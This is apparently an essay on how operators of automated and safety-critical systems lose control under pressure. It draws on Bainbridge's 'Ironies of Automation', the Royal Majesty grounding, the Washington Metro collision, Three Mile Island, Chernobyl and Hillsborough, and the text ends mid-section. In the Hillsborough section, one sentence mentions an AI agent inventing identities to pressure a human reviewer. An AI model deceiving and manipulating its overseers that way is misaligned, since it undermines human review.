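# How human operators lose control of automated systems under pressure

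## Operators, automation and authority: the basic ideas

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Pilots work this way for much of a flight, and so do the people who run power stations, metro lines and chemical plants. The operator is the person responsible for running or supervising such a system while it works, and is there largely for the moments when the automation fails or a situation arises that its designers did not expect. Since the late 1970s, investigators of serious accidents have repeatedly found operators who could not step in at that moment, or who stepped in and made matters worse. Some had switched off protection that was working, while others believed a false reading or kept to a rule that no longer fitted the situation.

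Most people know this arrangement from cars with driver assistance. The driver sets a speed, the car holds it and keeps to its lane, and the driver has to watch the road and brake if something goes wrong. Braking is then an override, meaning an operator's action that stops, reverses or replaces what the automation is doing. Part of the trouble is that the driver's job sounds easy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tried the company's Autopilot in 2016 and grew so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. He presumably knew the system's limits better than most of its buyers. The US road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes involving Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

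### Preventing, stopping and reviewing

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control means the technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight is either policy and governance or work done afterwards to detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to avoid the next one. In driving, a speed limiter and a brake pedal are forms of control, while a crash investigation is a form of oversight.

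The distinction between control and oversight blurs when a person watches a running system and can intervene, as an operator does. Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight, and they concede that oversight prevents a failure only if it leads to an act of control. They also acknowledge that the label can depend on where the system's boundary is drawn. For example, management can describe an inspector at the end of a production line as a separate check on the line or as one component of a larger system.

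The practical questions for an operator are how fast the system does harm and whether anyone can undo it. A bank that discovers a fraud in time can reverse the transaction. Nobody can supervise a fuel injection pump stroke by stroke, so engineers have to fix its limits in advance. Other systems fall between these cases and move slowly enough for a person to intervene, but only if that person can detect the failure. Detecting it may need an instrument, just as cars have speedometers because drivers judge speed poorly by eye.

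Preventive measures differ in how much they depend on people. An interlock is a device that makes an unsafe action physically or logically impossible while a danger lasts. A procedural control is a safety rule, which works only as long as people know and follow it.

### Why the remaining work gets harder

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why competent people fail at watching a machine that mostly works. Bainbridge wrote chiefly about industrial process plants. She began with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and tries to remove him from the system. The designer automates what he can specify and leaves the operator the tasks he cannot think how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, may come with little support, and amount to watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

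Taking over requires manual skill. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new value, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a once-skilled operator who has since spent his time monitoring may be a beginner again when he has to take over. If the plant then responds oddly, he will find it hard to tell whether the fault or his own clumsy correction is the cause. He also needs more skill than usual, because a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong.

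Knowledge of the process decays in a similar way. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

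The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge used vigilance experiments from around 1950 to question how well operators can monitor an automated system. The experiments indicated that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the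 trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

The owner of a plant installs a computer because it makes decisions faster than a person and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear on what basis the operator should accept some and reject others.

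She proposed modest remedies. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Her last irony was that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

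The paper builds its argument from many small studies, and no single experiment tests the whole chain of reasoning. Some of the findings go against it. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. The argument therefore counts against the assumption that removing tasks from people makes their job easier, not against automation itself. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to the specialists who design training and procedures. They tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without people who adapt.

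### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms that are now the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and automation. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off. For example, shortly after the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995, its navigator set the autopilot to follow the programmed track.

Misuse means overreliance, which leads people to monitor poorly or decide badly, and the same voyage is a clear example. In a letter of recommendations, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997) traced the error to the antenna cable of the ship's satellite positioning (GPS) receiver, which disconnected about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed alone, and nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change.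 Wind and sea pushed the ship west-southwest for more than a day while the officers plotted hourly positions from the same faulty receiver. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought they were, with 1,509 people aboard, all unharmed. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) lists the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first among the causes. A related term is automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports or advises without checking it against other evidence.

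Disuse is the opposite failing, in which people neglect automation that would help them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause of disuse is false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a dangerous condition exists in one hour out of 10,000, and a detector catches it 99 percent of the time but also sounds in 1 percent of the safe hours. Over 10,000 hours it will give about one true alarm and a hundred false ones, so an operator who learns to ignore the alarms will be right about 99 times in a hundred.

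Automation abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on the people left in the system. One example is the Washington Metro collision of 6 January 1996. Seven weeks earlier, a notice had forbidden controllers to let train operators drive manually except in an emergency. That evening it snowed, and trains began to slide past platforms. Train T-111 overran one station by all four cars and the next by one car. Because its front car had stopped outside the station limits, the train lost the speed setting for the stretch ahead and fell back to one that allowed 75 mph. The operator radioed that he had reached 75. The controller acknowledged the report and left the train in automatic mode. It ran through the last station and struck a parked train, killing T-111's operator. The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train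 T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) blames the transit authority's management and board. They had made automatic running standard in all weathers without understanding how the control system would behave, and had not allowed controllers to use their own judgement. Management had also failed to effectively enforce a ban on leaving standby trains at a terminus on the track used by incoming trains.

### What it means to lose control, and under what pressure

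Operators can lose control of a machine that is working exactly as designed. They have lost control when they lack any one of four things: an accurate picture of what is happening, the time to act, the means to act or the willingness to act. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had hours to act and a ship that would have responded to the helm, and lacked only an accurate picture. Operators lack the means when, as Manheim and Homewood describe, an organisation puts a person into an automated process just to satisfy a formal requirement and makes no provision for acting on that person's judgement. The means to act also depend on final authority, which is the right, fixed in advance, to have one's decision carried out when person and machine disagree.

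Willingness to intervene is harder for an outsider to see. The Metro controller told the NTSB that he was worried about the train's speed but did not feel he had an emergency in which he could "step in and overrule—put my job on the line". He had a radio and about a minute and a half to use it, from the operator's first report of the 75 mph limit until the train neared the station.

That remark points to one source of pressure, the superior who has forbidden the action or may punish it. Others work differently. Shortage of time cuts off thinking: Bainbridge found people impressive as problem solvers when unhurried and less effective when hurried. Alarms can damage the picture they are meant to supply, above all in an alarm flood, when more of them arrive in a short time than an operator can read and rank. (A slower version afflicts people who must approve a long series of requests. Their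 attention declines as the requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue.)

Schedule mainly affects operators' willingness, through production pressure, which is the pull of schedule, cost or output against a safety rule. The parked train at the Metro terminus was one of the standby trains that staff positioned so they could enter service quickly. Other people can affect an operator's picture of the situation as well as their willingness. On the *Royal Majesty*, the captain asked his chief officer whether he had seen the buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The chief officer answered that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had been unable to confirm it by eye, and the captain did not ask, so each man could draw reassurance from the other's confidence.

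Kahn and colleagues note that time constraints, workload and stress can either increase or reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine too much. Pressure alone is therefore not enough to predict which mistake an operator will make.

### Accident reports as evidence

Most of what is known about such events comes from official investigations, which draw on some evidence that is stronger than the rest. For the Metro collision, investigators had audio tapes, a computer log of train movements, tests of the brakes and signals, and interviews. The log recorded when the train entered and left each section of track, to within about a second, so the speeds calculated from it are averages and are less reliable for the shortest sections. The interviews conflicted in places. One controller said he had asked the superintendent several times for permission to run trains manually, and that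 the superintendent had refused each time. The superintendent did not recall any specific discussion but said he would have refused. The emergency brake button in the cab was found down. The train operator had died and could not say whether he had pressed it, but Metro officials concluded from the lack of skid marks that the impact had pushed it down.

Testimony can also conflict with physical evidence. The *Royal Majesty*'s chief officer said that at 17:00 and 18:00 he had compared the GPS with Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, and found their positions about a mile apart. His account is hard to reconcile with a position error that had been growing for about 29 hours by then and reached 17 miles less than five hours later.

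Hindsight bias can also distort how readers and investigators judge an accident. It is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it was. The NTSB faulted the *Royal Majesty*'s second officer for failing to act after "several cues" that the ship was off course. Some of these cues do look plain: lookouts reported a yellow light and then high red lights, and he acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. An earlier radar contact was less obviously a warning. It appeared at about the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the buoy, and it coincided with the buoy's plotted position on his display. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye. Readers who know the ship's true position know that this was not the expected buoy, but to him it appeared to be.

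The Metro tapes can mislead in the same way. Shortly before the crash, the controller asked whether the train had slowed, and the operator answered "35/35". He was most likely reading the first two figures on his console, which were the permitted and commanded speeds, and not the third, which was the train's actual speed. The log that investigators studied later shows that the train was doing more than 50, but the controller took the answer to mean that it was slowing for its stop.

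Researchers disagree about how far to take this. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has argued that investigators construct "situational awareness" after the event. He also once argued that errors do not truly exist, but later partly withdrew that claim. Manheim and Homewood reject both positions, holding that a failure has occurred when someone breaches a standard or does real harm, however the situation looked to the people in it. They do agree with Dekker that blaming "complacency" is often a way to avoid admitting that safety and operational goals were in conflict. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem. The ship was 17 miles off course whatever its officers believed, but whether they should have known depends on what each of them could see at the time and what else it could reasonably have meant.

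## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl: operators who switched off automatic protection

Operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 overrode automatic safety systems in the hours before their nuclear reactors were severely damaged. The American crew cut back emergency cooling because they misread the state of the plant, while the Soviet crew bypassed several protections to carry out a test. Some early investigators blamed each accident on operator error, but others found that the people who designed and regulated the plants and wrote their instructions bore much of the responsibility.

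### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurised water reactor. Pumps drove water through its core under high pressure, which kept the water liquid far above its normal boiling point. In the steam generators, this water heated a second circuit, which produced the steam that drove the turbine. Operators controlled the pressure in the first circuit with the pressuriser, a connected tank that held water with a cushion of steam above it.

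At 04:00 on 28 March 1979, with the reactor at 97 percent power, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The probable trigger was water that had leaked into the air lines controlling some valves, a fault that had occurred at least twice before. Without feedwater, the reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, which raised the pressure until a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before, and the coolant had to carry it away.

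Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close. It stuck open instead, and steam and water poured out through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on their panel led the crew to think the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not that the valve had closed. The plant had added the light after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier.

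Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, part of the emergency cooling system, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor circuit. The pressurizer gauge reading was high and still rising. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later told the Commission he had thought too much water was being injected. The crew then began to drain coolant through another line.

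In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity. By 06:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant, and the Commission expected no detectable illness from the radiation that escaped. It also found that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection pumps alone.

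### Why the level rose while water was escaping

The crew relied on the water level in the pressurizer to indicate how much water the whole circuit contained. This normally works, because the level is a reliable guide as long as liquid water fills everything except the top of the pressurizer. A leak elsewhere in the circuit lowers both the level and the pressure. But when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer, steam escapes from the cushion there and water from the rest of the circuit moves towards the opening.

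Several things raised the level in turn. In the first minute the crew pumped in more water than the valve let out. The steam generators then boiled dry, so the coolant heated up and expanded. Five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen so low that water in the reactor began to boil. Steam takes up much more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed liquid out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer. Similarly, when someone opens a warm bottle of fizzy drink, foam climbs the neck while the bottle loses its contents.

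The gauge therefore correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer, but that level no longer indicated how much water covered the core. Frederick throttled the pumps about a minute before the boiling began. The boiling then raised the pressurizer level further, which made his decision seem right.

Training had made his choice look like the safe one. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the system "go solid", which means to fill completely with water. Water hardly compresses, so without a cushion of steam even a small change in temperature or volume can make the pressure swing sharply and damage the system. The operators had no specific training in the opposite danger, boiling in the core. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that the plant would keep losing coolant until somebody closed a backup valve, known as the block valve. The panel displayed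 pressure and temperature, but no instrument combined the two to warn that the cooling water was turning to steam.

### Alarms that nobody could rank

More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, told the Commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. Several instruments ran off their scales, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, where the operators could not see them.

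A shift supervisor testified that, even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. People who work with that many lit alarms every day learn that a lit alarm seldom calls for action. Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that an operator had complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and that the utility had done nothing.

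The crew faced a second fault. The backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but a closed valve on each line blocked the water. Two lights on the panel indicated this. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found and opened the valves after eight minutes. The Commission concluded that the delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion and drew attention away from the relief valve.

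The operators saw other signs of the leak but explained them away. For example, the pipe leading from the relief valve was hot, and one procedure gave a temperature of 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. He thought the heat came from steam that had passed through before the valve closed. He had some reason to think so, because a valve had been leaking slightly and the pipe had run hot for weeks. Another procedure required the crew to close the block valve once the pipe passed 130°F, but the plant had kept running with the block valve open. Because everyone had tolerated the small leak, a hot pipe looked normal even when the leak was large.

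Water then filled the sump of the containment building, and the main coolant pumps began to shake violently because steam was passing through them. The crew feared that the shaking would damage the pumps or the pipes, so they switched off two pumps at 05:14 and the other two 27 minutes later. This ended the forced flow of coolant through the core. Somebody closed the block valve at 06:22. Accounts conflict about whose idea it was, and Frederick himself gave two explanations: that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. The crew did not restart high-pressure injection for almost another hour.

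### The warning from Davis-Besse

An earlier incident at another American plant had begun the same way. On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost its feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back high-pressure injection. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so its fuel gave off much less heat, and the incident did no serious harm.

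Several people warned of the danger, but none of their warnings led to new instructions for the crews. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and a senior engineer there urged the company, 13 months before Three Mile Island, to give operators clear instructions. In January 1978, an official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, warned that crews were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed how the water level could rise while pressure fell and sent his work to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to respond. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors before the accident, and the company had not told its customers.

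Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, discusses two of the manufacturer's internal memos from November 1977 in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. In one, an engineer named Kelly noted that the operators had stopped injection without regard to pressure, and he suggested guidelines in mild terms. A colleague named Walters replied nine days later that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. Walters assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction whenever a reactor lost coolant. They had just moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse, and neither man pointed this out.

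### Operator error or obedience to training

Other investigators had already named operator error as the fundamental cause when the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979. The Commission accepted that the event would have stayed minor if the operators, or their supervisors, had kept the cooling on, but it thought operator error did not explain enough. The operators were poorly trained, their procedures were confusing enough to lead them to the wrong action, and the earlier warnings had never reached them. The Commission was convinced that "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable", an idea the sociologist Charles Perrow later developed into his theory of normal accidents.

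Derivan goes further and denies that throttling the pumps was an operator error. According to him, Babcock & Wilcox stressed the danger of a solid system so heavily that operators who let injection fill the pressurizer would fail their certification exam. The company had not correctly analysed a leak from the top of the pressurizer, so it could not teach anyone to recognise one. He points out that five licensed operators at Davis-Besse either cut the injection or agreed with cutting it. The regulator objected that the plant's report did not call this an error, but the man mainly responsible for writing the report had been in the control room and would not have believed that it was one. Eighteen months later, the crew at Three Mile Island also cut the injection.

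This is good evidence against carelessness as the explanation, since two independent crews are unlikely to be careless in the same way at the same point. Derivan was a participant and has a stake in the question, but the Walters memo supports him. He also suspects that official investigators deliberately left out the manufacturer's ignorance, either to stay clear of a coming lawsuit or to avoid raising doubts about other reactors. This is less convincing, because he offers no direct evidence and the Commission wrote that the same lack of understanding existed within the regulator, the utility and its suppliers.

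Training explains the first five minutes better than the two hours that followed. The crew at Davis-Besse had learned the same rules but found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Their problem was easier because they had much less heat to remove, but their success shows that the training did not make the leak impossible to find. However, Derivan recalls that even after they understood why the gauge was off its scale, they were reluctant to restart injection because the gauge still read high.

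The Commission traced the gap in training to regulators' and manufacturers' focus on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which would leave no time for people to act and therefore needed an automatic response. Small leaks develop slowly and depend more on the operators. They received less analysis, even though a 1974 federal study had found them much more likely. A senior NRC official told the Commission that his colleagues had assumed an operator's presence could only help. Unlike the designers Bainbridge described, nuclear regulators trusted their operators, but they prepared them no better for an emergency.

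### Chernobyl: a test that ran late

Unit 4 at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet reactor that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and boiling water to remove the heat. The water also absorbed neutrons. Under some conditions, when more of it turned to steam, the water absorbed fewer neutrons, the chain reaction sped up and the extra heat produced still more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. The "voids" are bubbles of steam.

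The test concerned a safety system for powering the cooling pumps if the station lost its electricity supply, until backup generators took over. The trade magazine *Nuclear Engineering International* (NEI) explains that engineers wanted to supply power for part of this interval from a turbine still spinning after its steam had stopped. They should have tested the idea before Unit 4 entered service in December 1983. In trials at the station in 1982, the turbine had not supplied suitable current for long enough, and more trials followed in 1984 and 1985. The next was due on 25 April 1986, just before a shutdown for maintenance.

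*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, is the fullest official account. Usually known as INSAG-7, it includes the findings of a Soviet state commission. The crew had brought the reactor down to half power by 14:00, when they isolated the emergency core cooling system for the test. The controller of the Kiev electricity grid then asked for a delay, and the reactor continued to supply power until 23:10.

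Running at reduced power suppressed the reaction further, because a reactor produces xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons and accumulates for some hours after a cut in power. At 00:28, while the operators were switching between control systems, the reactor's output fell from about 500 megawatts to 30 or less. They withdrew control rods to compensate and by about 01:00 had steadied it at 200 megawatts. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but they went ahead and cut the steam to the turbine at 01:23:04.

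### What the crew disabled

Operators at Chernobyl could easily bypass some automatic shutdown signals by connecting a wire between accessible terminals, and the station's procedures permitted this in some circumstances. Four changes have figured in the debate about the accident. The IAEA report contains the following judgements on them, some from the advisory group and some from the Soviet commission.

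| Protection | What the crew did | Whether the rules allowed it | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Isolated it about 11 hours before the explosion | Yes, with the chief engineer's approval, according to the advisory group; the Soviet commission found a violation | None |
| Automatic shutdown of the reactor when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 00:43 | Yes, and at low power the procedures required it | None; leaving it active might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
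| Shutdown on low water in the steam drums | Left it at the lower of two settings | Technically no | None; the lower setting still worked |
| Turbine trip on low steam pressure | Reduced the pressure at which it would act | Yes | None |

Most of the bypasses were legitimate and none of them caused the explosion, so the common story that the crew caused the disaster by breaking every rule is wrong. The advisory group still thought that protection was taken too lightly, both by the crew and in the procedures. It cited the hours for which a vital cooling system was isolated while the reactor was running.

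The violation that did matter was running the reactor below its minimum "operating reactivity margin", which is roughly the number of control rods still effectively inside the core. Operators had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15, but no automatic system enforced this limit. The equipment that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. A calculation made after the accident put the margin just before the test at eight rods. The advisory group thought the operators probably did not know this. They used the margin to keep power evenly spread through the core, and nobody had told them that a low margin made the reactor less stable and left the rods too far out to stop it quickly.

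They had broken the same rule the previous morning, running for hours with a margin below 15. The Soviet commission assumed they did so knowingly, but added that this earlier breach had no effect on the accident. Whether or not they knew they were breaking the rule, they could have learned little from its wording about the risk.

### The shutdown button

At 01:23:40, about half a minute into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that power was too high and rising too fast. Six seconds after that, another signal indicated a ruptured fuel channel.

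The design of the control rods explains how a shutdown could have this result. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, and graphite absorbs neutrons much less well than water does. When a rod was fully withdrawn, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. Almost every rod had been withdrawn, so this happened in many places at once. Full insertion took 18 seconds, which was too slow to stop the surge.

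The Soviet commission concluded that pressing the button had initiated the accident. The advisory group said that nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but that the rods were probably a decisive contributory factor. If the group is right, the crew had no working means to act, because their strongest override made the reactor more dangerous for the first few seconds. This also undermines the group's claim in its first report, INSAG-1 (1986), that the blocked turbine trip "would have saved the reactor", because that trip would have inserted the same rods.

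### How the blame moved

In August 1986, four months after the Chernobyl accident, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff had caused it. A later article in NEI recounts that this position formed the basis of the report INSAG-1, and that Western nuclear professionals endorsed its emphasis on human error while reassuring the public about their own reactors.

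The experts in Vienna had left out the fault in the rods. Engineers had found it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, and the chief designer had promised changes that he never made. Within a week of the explosion, V.P. Volkov, who led a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, wrote to the institute's director and blamed the design of the core rather than the actions of the staff. Another group of experts reached a similar conclusion in late May. But at two meetings in June, a council under the same director reduced the causes to personnel errors.

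Some of the supposed violations were not violations. Soviet experts had told the advisory group that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, and INSAG-1 had given this some weight, but no such rule existed. INSAG-7, published in 1992, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to weak regulation. The group also wrote that its first account would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed the features of the rods.

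The group's most serious remaining charge against the crew was that they changed the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power, and "did not stop and think". Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who directed the test and went to prison for his part in the accident, rejected even this. Dyatlov (1995) wrote in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* that he chose 200 megawatts because it was enough for the test, not because the crew could not go higher. He said that he had picked 700 for incidental reasons and that the rules set no lower limit. He conceded that his operators had overlooked the fall in the margin from 15 rods to eight. By his calculation, those seven rods added about 0.14 percent to a void effect already between 2.5 and 3 percent.

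Dyatlov had an interest in blaming the designers, but the Soviet commission independently agreed with him on several points, including the missing power limit. His defence of the 200 megawatts is weaker because, even if he chose that level freely, he took the reactor into a condition that nobody had analysed for the test, without an independent review. A better procedure would have required him to stop after the power collapsed. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry summary updated in April 2026, similarly divides responsibility between a flawed design and inadequately trained staff.

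Production pressure contributed well before that night. The demand for electricity delayed the test and left the reactor in a poor state for it. The Soviet commission also said that the designers tended to keep a unit running where safety called for an automatic shutdown, and to give the protective task to the operator instead. For example, they rejected automatic switching between the two settings for low water in the steam drums because it would have shut down the reactor during disturbances it could otherwise keep running through, so operators had to switch by hand. It is harder to judge how much pressure the crew felt. Abandoning the test would presumably have meant waiting for another shutdown, but Dyatlov remembered the control room as calm when the operator pressed the button.

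### What changed in control rooms and procedures

The Commission on Three Mile Island argued that a few fairly cheap improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. The NRC later required several. Plants had to install indicators that showed the actual position of relief valves and instruments that showed how close the coolant was to boiling. They also had to show the most important safety readings on one display and review their control rooms, including the alarm panels, for problems that could confuse an operator.

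Emergency procedures also changed. The older ones required a crew to identify the accident before following the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis could lead them to the wrong instructions. The newer ones start from symptoms, such as whether water covers the core and whether heat is leaving it. Operators may reduce emergency injection only if the coolant is safely below its boiling point, so a high water level in the pressurizer is no longer enough.

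According to the IAEA, the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of Three Mile Island by 1986, including the need for better training and closer attention to how operators and machines work together. After Chernobyl it changed the RBMK quickly, and the designers announced the main technical measures within about six weeks. The Soviet commission observed that these measures did not fit the official claim that the staff alone were at fault. Plants added fixed absorbers to the core and kept the control rods partly inserted so that they would start to slow the reaction at once. They doubled the minimum margin from 15 rods to 30 and displayed it as a number in the control room. Soviet officials also told the advisory group that operators could no longer bypass the emergency protection while a reactor was at power. A new operating limit forbade it, and the bypass now needed two keys.

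## Hillsborough and the Dallas thunderstorms: giving way to a crowd and following one

The crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set protection aside because of what their training, instruments or a test plan led them to believe. Other people can also lead an operator to set protection aside. At Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield in 1989, a steward opened an exit gate while the crowd outside was in a dangerous crush. More than 2,000 people came through it, many of them into two pens that were already full, and 97 died. Near Dallas in 1997, airline pilots flew into thunderstorms more often when another aircraft had just taken the same route.

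Both cases are about people setting aside a procedural control, not about a machine. At Hillsborough, spectators were supposed to enter through turnstiles, which let in one person at a time, and to use the wide exit gates only for leaving. In the Dallas case, the control was pilots' training to stay out of strong storms.

A crowd can influence an operator in two ways. It can pressure him by making refusal painful, dangerous or embarrassing, even if his view of the facts stays the same. The crowd need not be real, as an AI agent has invented identities to pressure a reviewer. A crowd can also serve as evidence, because an operator who sees many people doing something may conclude that they know it is safe. Pressure is easier to resist when someone else has to make the decision or when the unsafe action is impossible. An operator who is copying others needs to find out how much they know.

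The psychologist Solomon Asch produced both effects in the 1950s with a task that people almost never got wrong on their own. He asked groups of young men to say aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one man in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with them in about a third of those rounds, although about a quarter of participants never did. In interviews afterwards, some said they had begun to doubt their own eyes, while others had known the right answer but did not want to stand out. Far fewer gave way when they could write their answers in private, which removed most of the pressure but left the evidence unchanged, or when one other person in the group answered correctly.

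### Seven turnstiles for 10,100 people

Liverpool and Nottingham Forest were due to kick off at 3 pm on 15 April 1989 in an FA Cup semi-final. The FA Cup is England's main knockout competition. Many Liverpool supporters had tickets for the West Terrace, a standing area split into fenced pens. The most recent official account is *The Hillsborough Disaster* (2025), by the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales. It includes the findings of Operation Resolve, a parallel investigation into the planning of the match and the police response.

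The IOPC explains in *The Operation Resolve investigation* that the danger outside the ground was predictable from simple arithmetic. All 10,100 Liverpool supporters with standing tickets had to enter through seven turnstiles at Leppings Lane, or 1,443 people per turnstile. Each turnstile could admit at most 750 people an hour, so letting everyone in would take almost two hours even without interruptions. Nottingham Forest's standing supporters had 42 turnstiles, or about 500 people per turnstile, and could have entered in 40 minutes.

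The police repeated their arrangements for the 1988 semi-final, which they regarded as a success, but the turnstile arrangements had changed since then and fewer officers were on duty. The match commander, Chief Superintendent David Duckenfield, had never commanded a major football match. His orders contained no instructions for managing a crowd outside the Leppings Lane turnstiles, a known bottleneck. In 1985 police officers had proposed redesigning the entrance, but the club rejected the proposal because of the cost. John Cutlack, a structural engineer who advised Operation Resolve, thought the redesign could have prevented the disaster. By his strict reading of the safety standards of the day, the West Terrace could safely hold 3,089 people, but the club had sold about 7,200 tickets for it.

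The crowd outside began to build up at about 2.15 pm. At around 2.30 pm Duckenfield considered delaying the kick-off and decided against it. According to the IOPC's *The events of 15 April 1989*, he relied on a very limited set of criteria fixed in advance and did not ask for the turnstile counts, which were available in the club's control room. Liverpool FC reported evidence from the inquests that 4,600 ticket-holders had still not passed through the seven turnstiles by 2.45 pm. At 5,250 people an hour, the last of them would have entered at about 3.38 pm. An expert witness, Mr Hopkins, said he would have known from this number that he had "definitely got to put the kick-off back".

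A delay to kick-off would have removed the deadline, though it would not have made the turnstiles faster. It was also the only override Duckenfield could have used without sending people into the ground more quickly.

### What Gate C relieved and what it released

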